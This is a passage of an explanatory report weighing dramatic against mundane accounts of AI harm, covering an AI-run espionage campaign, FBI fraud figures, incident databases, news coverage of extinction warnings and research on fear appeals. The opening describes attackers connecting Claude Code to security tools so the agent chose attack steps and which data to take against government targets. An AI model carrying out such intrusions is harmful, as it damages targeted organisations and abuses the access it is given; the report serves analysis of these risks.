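In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that comes much closer to the dramatic account. Verizon's researchers call it a "watershed moment" and the first documented state-sponsored campaign carried out largely by AI. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to freely available security-testing tools. The agent then worked through the stages of the attack, choosing its next steps and which data to take. Guru and colleagues report that the attackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

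The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, but its list of techniques doesn't explain why. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that Guru and colleagues rated low-risk. It stood out because the attackers built software around the model that let the model join ordinary steps into one continuous operation.

The case supports parts of both the dramatic and the mundane accounts. A machine acted largely by itself against important targets, but it used tools that defenders could already study, and a network that was hard to enter by familiar means would presumably have been hard for this agent to enter too. Defenders have less time to respond, though, because an agent doesn't need to stop and work out what to try next.

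Hughes and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite a rebuttal suggesting that such uses of AI often fail, and observe that the striking cases come almost always from state-linked groups, which have money and skills that forum users lack. Even if the agent failed often, an attacker loses little from a failed attempt when a machine can make another. A more serious objection to drawing large conclusions is that one campaign shows what a capable group could do in 2025, but not how many groups were doing it.

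### AI in the fraud figures

Victims' complaints give a different view because they report the harm done. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, out of just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in reported losses that year.

| 2025 complaints to the FBI | Number | Reported losses |
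|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| Internet-enabled fraud | 452,868 | $17.7 billion |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion |
| Complaints labelled AI-related | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million |

(The AI label can apply to a complaint of any type, so the rows overlap.)

Reported losses from AI-related complaints were nearly 28 times those from ransomware. That comparison overstates the case for the mundane account because the FBI's ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no loss. An attack that stops a hospital from treating patients for a week may therefore add little to the figure.

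Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or about 71 percent, of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. People over 60 lost the most. PPC Land reports that they filed 3,143 of the complaints and lost $352 million, or about $112,000 per complaint.

The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, almost double the $20,700 average for all complaints. Investment scams account for most of the AI-related losses, and they involve large sums with or without AI. The average investment complaint involved more than $118,000. The higher average for AI-related complaints therefore doesn't show that AI makes fraud twice as lucrative.

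SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor, and the FBI says the number may be too low. Victims can only mention AI if they noticed or suspected it. They may not notice it in cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI attributes most of this fraud to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. Workers contact victims on social media or a dating app, win their trust over a long exchange of messages, and steer them to a fake trading site. A chatbot could write many of those messages, and the victim would have no way of knowing.

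Complaints could also overstate the use of AI. A complaint about a bogus fund that promised profits from AI trading might mention AI even if the fraudster never used any. But the larger uncertainty is surely about AI use that victims couldn't detect.

Taken at face value, the figures fit neither the mundane account nor the dramatic one well. AI-related complaints made up 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of the losses. Fraud was already an industry before chatbots, with scripts, call centres and a captive workforce. A bank that trains its staff to spot synthetic voices but neglects ordinary impersonation would be preparing for a small part of the problem, even though voice fraud is one of the mundane risks.

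Money is also a bad measure of some of these harms. People under 20 sent the FBI 11,316 reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim unless they pay or send more. Their reported losses came to $1.3 million, about $115 per report, so a budget based on dollar losses would put almost nothing into protecting them. The FBI doesn't say how many of the images were AI fakes.

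### Why the forums and the company disagree

Hughes and colleagues observed patchy adoption and much disappointment, while Guru and colleagues observed riskier behaviour becoming more common. Both could be right, because they studied different people doing different things.

| Source | What it records | Data end | What it largely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | What people on open crime forums write | July 2026 | Closed groups, states, people who keep successes quiet |
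| Guru and colleagues | What banned users asked Claude to do | March 2026 | Other companies' models, models on private machines, users nobody caught |
| Verizon | How attackers broke into organisations | October 2025 | Fraud against individuals |
| FBI | What victims reported | December 2025 | Unreported crimes, AI that victims couldn't notice |

The most important difference is that Anthropic's data shows what people ask for, while forum posts describe whether it worked. A beginner who asks Claude for malware and gets a program that doesn't work may appear in Anthropic's data as an attacker developing malware, and may also complain on a forum that AI is useless. Anthropic's 67 percent and the forums' disappointment may therefore describe the same attempts.

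The two sources cover different people as well. Forums that anyone can join attract hobbyists and small-time fraudsters, while Anthropic's records also include the state-sponsored group behind the espionage campaign. The later months of those records probably under-represent criminals who tried AI once and went back to their old scripts.

Researchers disagree about which attackers AI helps most. Guru and colleagues write that low- and mid-skill attackers increasingly use models for live operations, and they found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an attacker's technical sophistication and the other parts of the risk score. If they are right, the number of capable attackers could grow quickly, and defenders should worry about the volume of attacks. Hughes and colleagues think AI mainly helps people who can already program, which would mean the same capable people get somewhat faster.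 The risk score doesn't resolve this, because it measures how alarming an account is, not whether the attack worked. Anthropic could help by reporting how often its low-skill and skilled users each appeared to get into a real network.

### Evidence from 2026

The disagreement narrowed in early 2026. Hughes and colleagues extended their study to 10 July and found that forum users took up Claude for coding in large numbers from January, as the software industry was doing. Their sample grew by about 77,000 AI-related threads in seven months, at roughly four times the earlier monthly rate, though changes in what the archive collected could account for some of the increase.

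Most of the coding was for ordinary software used by illegal businesses. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful, and people kept announcing finished projects and then failing to make money from them. AI agents took over some dull administrative jobs. People also talked more about phone farms, collections of real handsets that make bots look like ordinary users. Demand for AI skills rose and prices for software work fell. Hughes and colleagues concluded that there was no empirical evidence, up to mid-2026, that AI had seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime.

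This update is weaker than the original study. Of the 575 threads the researchers read for it, a language model picked 548, and they had earlier found that this kind of selection exaggerates the prominence of coding. The surge in coding talk is probably real, since mentions of Claude across all the threads also rose sharply. But with such a small random sample, the researchers were much less likely to notice anything they weren't looking for.

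IBM (2026) published a higher estimate on 29 July, classing about one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled. The Ponemon Institute conducted the IBM-sponsored study of 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The FBI's 2 percent is not directly comparable, because it is a share of complaints, most of them from people who had lost money to a scam, rather than of break-ins at organisations. IBM's figure also depends on what counts as AI-enabled. It could include both a phishing email that a chatbot tidied up and an intrusion that an agent ran, which a security team would want to handle very differently. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that attackers used impersonation, including voice and text-message phishing, in the most damaging breaches, which fits the shift to phone-based attacks that Google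 Cloud described.

IBM's report came out in the second half of 2026, but the breaches in it happened earlier, as did everything else described here except the last ten days of the forum study. The evidence therefore supports the mundane picture well for 2025 and, on open forums, for the first half of 2026. That picture is mostly of criminals using models that anyone could buy at the time, which were weaker at hacking than restricted ones such as Claude Mythos. A security team that waits for Verizon's next edition will be planning with evidence at least several months old.

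## Which AI incidents are recorded and covered in the news

Breach reports and complaint figures take months to compile and cover only crime. Two public lists, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, give a wider and quicker view of AI harms. Both depend mainly on news stories, so they rarely include harms that no journalist has written about.

### The AI Incident Database

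Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document to this database, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask editors to check that a specific event involving an AI system happened, that someone suffered harm or nearly did, that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the system, and that at least one source supports the essentials. Editors don't investigate whether the allegations are true, which is why many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

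A voice-cloning scam counts as a near harm if a bank employee steps in just before the victim sends the money. A robot that detects its own odd movements and switches itself off usually doesn't count, because its safeguard worked. Forecasts and thought experiments don't normally count as incidents either. Editors can file a danger as an "issue" if it hasn't yet led to an event.

To avoid duplicates, editors group all reports of the same event under one incident number. If 40 newspapers cover one robotaxi crash and a lawsuit follows, all the documents count as one incident. This stops a famous event from dominating the total, but it also hides how large a harm was. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance-scam ring accused of using voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. Incident 1825 is a driverless bus that hit a stone wall in the Japanese city of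 Toyooka and injured nobody. Two Florida households have a record each because scammers sent them AI-made pictures of their missing dogs and asked for vet's fees, so a simple count gives these two scams twice the weight of the Taiwanese case.

Editors may give one episode within a larger campaign its own record, but only if sources document it independently and researchers would want to find it separately. If a study reports a pattern without identifiable cases, they file it as an issue. These rules are sensible for a library of cases, but they make the database a poor measure of industrialised harm, where most cases are too small to interest a reporter.

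### The OECD's monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to record AI incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the steps the OECD has used since November 2024.

1. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI.
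2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. An event that starts as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles look like hazards.
4. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm. It works from three articles in different outlets, which the software chooses partly by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
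5. The software finds the 10 existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

An event is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harmed people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, as PromptLock could, is a hazard.

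The software collects articles for four days after an event. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a story that runs for weeks may count several times. The software can also fail to merge closely related stories from the same day. The monitor has one entry for 12 September 2026 on AI company leaders calling for slower development and another on two of the same leaders agreeing to slow down.

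### How a meeting became a hazard

In April 2026, US officials met the heads of large banks to discuss Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Software turned a news article about the meeting into an OECD entry titled *US Regulators Warn Banks of AI-Driven Cyber Risks from Anthropic Model*. A language model also wrote the attached explanation, in which it classed the event as a hazard because the article described a plausible risk of cyberattacks but no actual harm.

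The summary names the Treasury Secretary as Janet Yellen and the model as "Claude Mitos". Yellen had left office in January 2025, and Scott Bessent was secretary at the time. The language model that wrote the summary may have taken Yellen's name from older training data. "Mitos" is Spanish for "myths", so that error may come from an article in another language. The OECD marks such text as AI-generated and warns that it doesn't verify the information it collects.

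A reader who follows the news will spot both mistakes, but it is harder to notice that the entry records officials' concern about a danger, not something an AI system did to a bank. A warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should prepare for a wave of urgent software fixes also became an entry in the OECD's monitor, *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation*. When officials talk about cyber hazards more often, the number of cyber hazards in the monitor will rise, and officials could then cite that rise as a reason for concern.

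There is a good argument for recording warnings, because people with access to a new model may see a danger long before it hurts anyone, and a list limited to incidents with victims would not help prevent the first attack. But the monitor puts warnings in the same category as dangerous events that caused no harm, such as a malfunction when nobody was nearby. Giving warnings their own label would let researchers separate the two.

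Of 20 entries dated 12 to 14 September 2026, 11 were incidents and nine were hazards. Eight of the hazards were warnings about AI or promises to develop it more slowly, from people including China's spy chief, the UN's human rights commissioner and 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize. The ninth was Meta's launch of an AI assistant. In one of the incidents, New York authorities closed 12 websites that showed deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people. The closure counts as one entry, as does a television interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

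### What the records contain

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026.

| Type of incident | New records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | 18% |
| Political and civic influence | 25 | 17% |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 | 13% |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% |
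| Fake sexual images | 12 | 8% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 8% |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | 7% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7% |
| Policing, surveillance and automated decisions | 8 | 5% |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | 3% |

The list is mostly mundane, with scams at the top and more invented legal citations than cyberattacks, so journalists and editors do not care only about the spectacular. The database therefore gives little support to the claim that public records of AI harm favour dramatic events, though this is partly because its rules exclude forecasts.

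Atherton warns against treating the numbers as frequencies, and the second row shows why. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search back through local coverage. Fourteen of the 25 political records concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Without one editor's decision to search there, the category would have been less than half the size. The search recorded cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but correcting for that bias in coverage skewed the count toward Kosovo.

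### Comparing the records with other counts

The database logged 346 cases worldwide in 2025, according to TechRound (2026). The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints that year, about 65 times as many, even though these came only from people who complained to one country's police. One record can cover thousands of victims, so the number of records doesn't show how many victims there were.

The gap is at least as wide for fake sexual images. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's Grok chatbot was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour during the scandal over its image tool. In the three months covered by Atherton's roundup, the database gained 12 records of this type from all sources.

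California offers a better test, because it requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those mandatory reports with the self-driving incidents in the database, month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. (The paper gives this as 85 months, but the dates span 74.) The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

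The correlation between the monthly numbers of news-based incidents and collisions was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The number of news-based incidents therefore accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation in collisions. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for delays in news coverage, raised the correlation to only 0.199, which was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also used each series to classify every month into a phase, such as rapid growth or a steady high level. The two classifications agreed in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

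This comparison is slightly unfair to the database. Companies in California must report minor bumps, which the database's editors wouldn't record, and its self-driving incidents include some from outside the state and some involving Teslas with a human driver in charge. Even so, someone with only the news record couldn't have told which months were bad on California's roads. McGregor, one of the researchers making this criticism, also helped write the database's editorial guide.

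The number of crashes also depends on miles driven, so a company that doubles its fleet will probably have more crashes even if each car is as safe as before. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents in the database per million miles fell between late 2020 and late 2024 while the raw number stayed flat, but the fall could easily have been chance (p = 0.274). Nobody has an equivalent measure for deepfakes. The researchers used the popularity of free deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in, which can't show how often people used the software to hurt anyone.

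The database can also influence the news it draws on. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post it published in 2026, which stated that deepfake-enabled fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a story headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The blog post was not a study, so the headline overstated the evidence, this time for a mundane harm. The post's conclusion may well be correct, given what the FBI and others have found about fraud, but a reader who saw both might have thought that two independent sources agreed.

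### Harms that leave few records

Some harms involve no single event that would make the news. Simon Mylius, who studies incident data at MIT, told Booth that disinformation and the erosion of privacy and rights are "less obvious when an individual incident happens", but add up. An employer's software might reject thousands of suitable applicants without any of them learning why. Only five of the 148 new records concerned jobs, prices or profiling, and most of those that Atherton describes entered the database as allegations against named companies.

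Other harms go unrecorded because victims don't report them. A teenager blackmailed with a fake nude may tell nobody, and a newspaper that learned of it would have good reasons not to publish details. Journalists cover only some of the cases they hear about, and not every article they write reaches the database.

Even when a scam is recorded, the record may not identify the software used. Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Atherton told Booth that reports of scams on Facebook or Instagram implicate Meta but don't identify which tools the scammers used. A regulator who ranked AI companies by their number of incidents would therefore be most lenient toward developers whose tools are hardest to trace.

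Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, as it did for California's cars. Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) require companies to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. The new duties will therefore improve the official record of severe events, but records of small, frequent harms will still depend on journalists, complaints and surveys.

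### How newspapers cover AI

The most recent large study of AI news coverage, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), released 12,924 articles from 12 news sources, each labeled with its moral, how positive it was and the industry it concerned. It describes a cautionary bias in North American news compared with the rest of the world. Cautionary stories aren't necessarily dramatic, though, since a warning about invented court citations would also count.

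*Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading US daily newspapers, found cautious coverage that emphasised everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures. By contrast, academics told Chubb and colleagues in 2020 that stories about everyday uses were missing. Reporters may have found more everyday uses to write about once ChatGPT appeared, or the academics may have been thinking of films and novels as well as newspapers. The newspaper study also found that articles were more positive when only an AI tool's developers or sellers discussed it.

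The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises another study of three newspapers, which found that all three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The researchers argue that journalists take part in a public drama about the technology as well as reporting on it. Both studies could be right, because a newspaper can write mostly about AI in offices and classrooms and still compare it to nuclear weapons to convey how much is at stake.

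Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, counted the types of AI risk in news articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to extract 36,793 negative effects of AI from 12,385 of the articles and to sort the effects into seven categories of risk. The model's sorting agreed well with the researchers' own on 300 examples. An article could fall into several categories.

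In the US, 37 percent of these articles covered social, economic or environmental harms, such as inequality, and 31 percent covered malicious use, including disinformation and cyberattacks. Twenty percent covered the safety and failures of AI systems. This category includes chatbots with weak safeguards as well as extinction and loss of control, so extinction must have appeared in fewer than one in five of the US articles. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about the weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote more about catastrophe. Risks from people's dealings with AI, such as relying on it too much, got the least coverage, at about 9 percent overall.

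These results suggest that newspapers did not mostly cover AI as a catastrophe, at least until late 2024. But the researchers could download only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free outlets. They also gave a front-page story about extinction the same weight as a short item on page 20. Coverage varied between countries too. In Spanish newspapers during ChatGPT's first year, risks to civilisation and humanity were among the risks they covered most often.

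None of these studies compares coverage with the amount of harm, though the first step of the distraction hypothesis is about that comparison. Researchers have made it for causes of death, using official statistics. *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (Combs and Slovic, 1979) examined two US newspapers on opposite coasts. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents did, yet the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease. Homicide's share of the space was also far larger than its share of deaths. Nobody can yet make this comparison for AI, because AI harms have no standard record equivalent to a death certificate.

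Newspapers don't aim to cover causes of death in proportion to the number of people each one kills. Readers learn things from a murder report that they wouldn't learn from a report of another heart attack, including that a killer may be at large. The mismatch between coverage and deaths becomes a problem when readers use the news to judge how likely each danger is, or when a government uses it to set priorities.

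### The extinction coverage of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 percent. On the BBC's Newsnight, the presenter responded "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable".

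That exchange comes from Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Ball points out that Bostrom and others had been making such claims for years, and complains that journalists rarely asked where the claims came from. In Ball's view, journalists assumed that the people who build AI must know best, which let the industry set the terms of the debate. Linehan (2026), in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, also found that the coverage didn't give readers enough answers.

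Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, is much harsher. He blames media that depend on advertising and notes that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. His criticism of the coverage is stronger than his argument against the danger. He attacks the idea that software will gain human-level awareness, but Coxon's warning was about self-improving systems, which could do damage without it. Coxon's short time at Anthropic is also no reason to doubt Hinton, who has worked on AI for decades. Bode accepts that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast and widespread.

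Several critics thought the coverage was a distraction but disagreed about what it distracted from. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thought it drew attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Bode thought it drew attention away from the collapse of US regulators. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, opposed rushed new rules and quoted Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who worried that talk of new legal regimes would distract from enforcing existing law. None of these complaints centred on fraud and fake images, the harms with the best evidence.

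Defenders of the coverage can argue that it is news when people who build a technology believe it may kill everyone, even if they are wrong. They can also point to results. Within days, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed to slow the development of frontier models and accept independent oversight, and US lawmakers proposed severe penalties for building superintelligence. A sceptic would reply that a company's promise is easy to make, and Bode thinks Altman and Elon Musk exploited the fear. Both sides could still agree that a reporter who repeats "10 percent" should ask how Hubinger arrived at it, because an estimate without a method is only an opinion.

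A good test of whether the extinction stories pushed out others would be to count articles about fraud or fake sexual images before, during and after the wave. The OECD's entries for 12 to 14 September provide only limited evidence. Eleven of the 20 were incidents, including deepfakes in a Bosnian election and a police officer who used a licence-plate database to track a victim of domestic violence, so editors were still covering such cases. But an entry counts once whether one newspaper covered the event or a thousand did, so the list doesn't show how much coverage these cases received. According to the OECD's page at the time, incidents had also fallen as a share of all AI news. That would happen if warnings and debate had displaced reports of harm, but also if there was more AI news of every kind.

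## When frightening messages lead people to prepare

A frightening story about AI improves preparedness only if it leads people to do something useful. Psychologists have studied why some dangers frighten people out of proportion to the harm they cause. They have also studied, mostly in public health, what makes frightened people act.

### Why some dangers frighten people more than others

The availability heuristic, or judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, is one possible link between news coverage and fear. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans to estimate how many people die each year from 41 causes. On average, people thought accidents killed about as many as disease, although disease killed far more. The newspapers that Combs and Slovic examined also overrepresented accidents relative to disease. Readers may have learned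 this bias from the coverage, or readers and editors may both be more interested in accidents.

Slovic later found that dread and unfamiliarity explain much of how people see a hazard. Dread is high when a danger seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity is high when a danger is new, invisible or poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings mostly followed yearly deaths, ranked it 20th. Samet and Burke wrote in *Communicating Risk in an Age of Terror* that the attacks of 11 September 2001 met every criterion for a dreaded event.

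A machine that escapes its operators would score high on both qualities, while phishing would score low. Even before the recent wave of AI, people feared dramatic computer attacks more than common ones. In Chapman University's 2015 survey of American fears, cyberterrorism ranked second, behind government corruption and ahead of identity theft and credit card fraud, although nobody had yet carried out the kind of attack the word suggests.

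Strong emotion can also make people ignore the odds. In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid an imagined chance of losing $20, or of getting a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For the shock, the typical amounts were $7 at 1 percent and only $10 at 99 percent.

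The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect. The invented bank's best purchase depended on whether a backup system cut the yearly chance of a disastrous attack to 0.95 percent or 0.85 percent. A director picturing the payment system failing may find the two numbers equally alarming and want the backup system either way. Similarly, Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) warns that fear of terrorism can far exceed the statistical risk and lead people to trade away freedoms for security.

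### How a frightened person decides what to do

A fear appeal is a message meant to change behaviour by describing a threat. The most widely used account of how people respond to fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. Renaud and Dupuis (2019) describe it in *Cyber Security Fear Appeals* as two judgements followed by one of two reactions.

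1. *The threat.* The person judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If either seems trivial, they ignore the message.
2. *The response.* If the threat worries them, they judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. *The reaction.* If they think they can do something effective, they deal with the danger. If not, they deal with the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting whoever raised it.

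Suppose a bank emails its staff that criminals can now imitate any executive's voice. A payments clerk has read about a theft at another bank and believes it could happen to her. If the email tells her to call the executive back on the number in the staff directory, and explains that this works even against a perfect imitation, she can deal with the danger. If the email only warns her, she can relieve her worry only by not thinking about it or by deciding that the security department exaggerates.

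The model implies that a frightening message without useful advice could do harm, and institutions disagree about whether to use fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work. Renaud and Dupuis point to two programmes that backfired. Scared Straight took teenagers with behavioural problems into prisons, where inmates tried to frighten them out of crime, and later studies found that it did harm. Another programme gave teenagers a baby doll to look after, to show them how hard parenthood is, and a 2016 evaluation found that participants were more likely to become pregnant as teenagers. But both programmes put teenagers through an experience that may have affected them in ways other than by frightening them (some may have enjoyed looking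 after the doll), so they are weak evidence about written or broadcast warnings.

### What 248 samples showed

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, 2015) combined 127 papers covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another).

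That is a modest effect. The average person who saw the frightening message would follow the advice more closely than about 61 of 100 people in the comparison group, compared with 50 if the message had no effect. The messages did much more to frighten people than to persuade them. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, it rose by 0.88 standard deviations, which would make the average person who saw the message more afraid than about 81 of 100 people in the comparison group.

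Some kinds of message worked better than others. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how precise each estimated average is.

| Tannenbaum's comparison | Effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the advice works or that the audience can follow it / says neither | 0.41 to 0.49 | 0.16 to 0.22 |
| Recommends doing something once / repeatedly | 0.42 to 0.52 | 0.18 to 0.24 |
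| Uses vivid images / relies on words | 0.27 to 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.35 |

Warnings that included efficacy information, which tells people what to do, that it works and that they can do it, were associated with an effect more than twice as large as warnings without it. Vivid pictures made no difference. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening didn't help either. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, the effect of highly frightening messages was only 0.02 larger than that of moderate ones, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a sober description of AI fraud with a terrifying one therefore probably makes it little more persuasive.

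Frightening messages still worked without efficacy information, which tells people that they can act and that acting will help, but they worked less well. They had a significant effect in the wrong direction in nine of 154 samples, compared with three of 94 for messages that included it, a difference that could easily be chance. On average, then, the experiments contradict the prediction that fear without advice backfires. The prediction may still be partly right, because studies that expose the same person to different levels of fear find that persuasion rises with fear and then falls.

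The comparisons in the table have a weakness that the overall average does not, because they compare different experiments. Within each experiment, participants were randomly assigned to see the frightening message or not, but the experiments themselves were not randomly assigned to recommend a one-time action, such as vaccination, or a repeated one, such as daily exercise. Experiments about one-time actions may therefore differ from the others in ways unrelated to how often people must act.

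### Telling people that the advice works

Efficacy information can tell people that the recommended action works, that they are able to do it, or both. Tannenbaum counted a message as having efficacy information if it made either claim. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated the two in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and counting only intentions and behaviour. Messages had an average effect of 0.35 when they said the action works and 0.18 when they didn't mention this. Telling people they were able to do it made no detectable difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without).

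By this evidence, the bank's email should explain why ringing back defeats a cloned voice, and can leave out the line about how easy it is. But Bigsby and Albarracín found only one paper that had varied the reassurance that an action is easy separately from the claim that it works, so they had little evidence on this point. Actually being able to ring back may still matter a great deal, since a clerk who can't find the staff directory won't do it, however well she understands the reason.

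Their results by subject are less encouraging for applying this research to AI. About 80 percent of the messages concerned health. The effect was 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight, but 0.13 for driving and 0.06 for the environment and social concerns. People can act on their own cancer risk by booking a test. Environmental messages often ask one person for a small contribution to a problem whose solution depends on millions of others, and warnings about catastrophic AI do the same. Tannenbaum found no overall difference between health and other subjects, but she also counted attitudes, which people can change without having to act.

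### *American Blackout*

In October 2013 the National Geographic Channel broadcast *American Blackout*, a documentary-style drama about a cyberattack that cuts off electricity across the United States for ten days. Looting and deaths follow, and the government fails to cope. The only people who have prepared are a family who retreat to the mountains with food and weapons and refuse to help their neighbours. The film includes almost nothing about how to prevent such an attack.

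Researchers at the University of Utah collected 16,501 tweets with the film's hashtag from the first night and the next 12 hours, and classified 1,649 of them. About 36 percent suggested that the writer felt at risk, and 26 percent that the attack would be severe. Only 20 percent mentioned any response to an attack, and none mentioned anything individuals could do to prevent it. Roughly one in six expressed fatalism or a wish not to think about the subject, and these tweets were much more likely than the others to mention the threat. The researchers concluded that extreme scenarios without useful advice are counterproductive.

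The tweets fit the extended parallel process model, but they can't support such a strong conclusion. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how fatalistic the same people would have been after a calmer film or no film. Five in six tweets showed no fatalism, and about 70 percent were reposts. Some may have been jokes, and people who tweeted that they wouldn't survive may still have prepared.

Some viewers planned to prepare. About 7.5 percent of the tweets mentioned something people could do for themselves once an attack had happened, usually stocking up like the family in the film. One viewer intended to buy a few gallons of water, which would help in any long power cut, including one caused by a storm, though it would not stop a cyberattack. A dramatic story can therefore prepare people for an ordinary emergency if the same supplies are useful in both, but a bunker does not protect anyone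 from a phishing email.

### Warnings about information security

Experiments on security warnings use messages closer to those a bank or an employer would send. *The Effectiveness of Abstract Versus Concrete Fear Appeals in Information Security* (Schuetz, Lowry and colleagues, 2020) reports three such experiments, in which concrete warnings worked better than abstract ones and changed whether people complied as well as what they said they would do. An abstract warning might be that cybercriminals threaten the company's data, and a concrete one that someone who steals a reused password can open the payroll system this afternoon.

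A message can be concrete without being dramatic. The payroll warning describes an ordinary crime in a way that lets an employee see herself as the victim, which she needs to do to judge the threat. "AI could bring down the financial system" is far more dramatic but quite abstract.

Making a warning more prominent seems to help a little. *When information security depends on font size* reports an experiment with about 1,500 people in which more noticeable and more threatening warnings slightly raised fear and the intention to act, but didn't change how vulnerable people felt. People who saw the least prominent warning scored slightly lower than people who saw none, although that difference could be due to chance.

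Renaud and Dupuis raise a problem peculiar to this field. Phishing messages often frighten people into acting before they think, for instance by telling them that their account is about to close. A security department that sends alarming emails with urgent instructions is training its staff to obey that kind of message. It could reduce the risk by describing the danger without demanding an immediate click.

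### Seeing other people prepare

Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2012), in *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards*, measured what households had done rather than what they felt. In telephone interviews in 2007 and 2008, they asked adults in 3,300 American households whether the household had made an emergency plan, stored supplies, bought safety items or copied important documents. On average, households had done 1.2 of the four.

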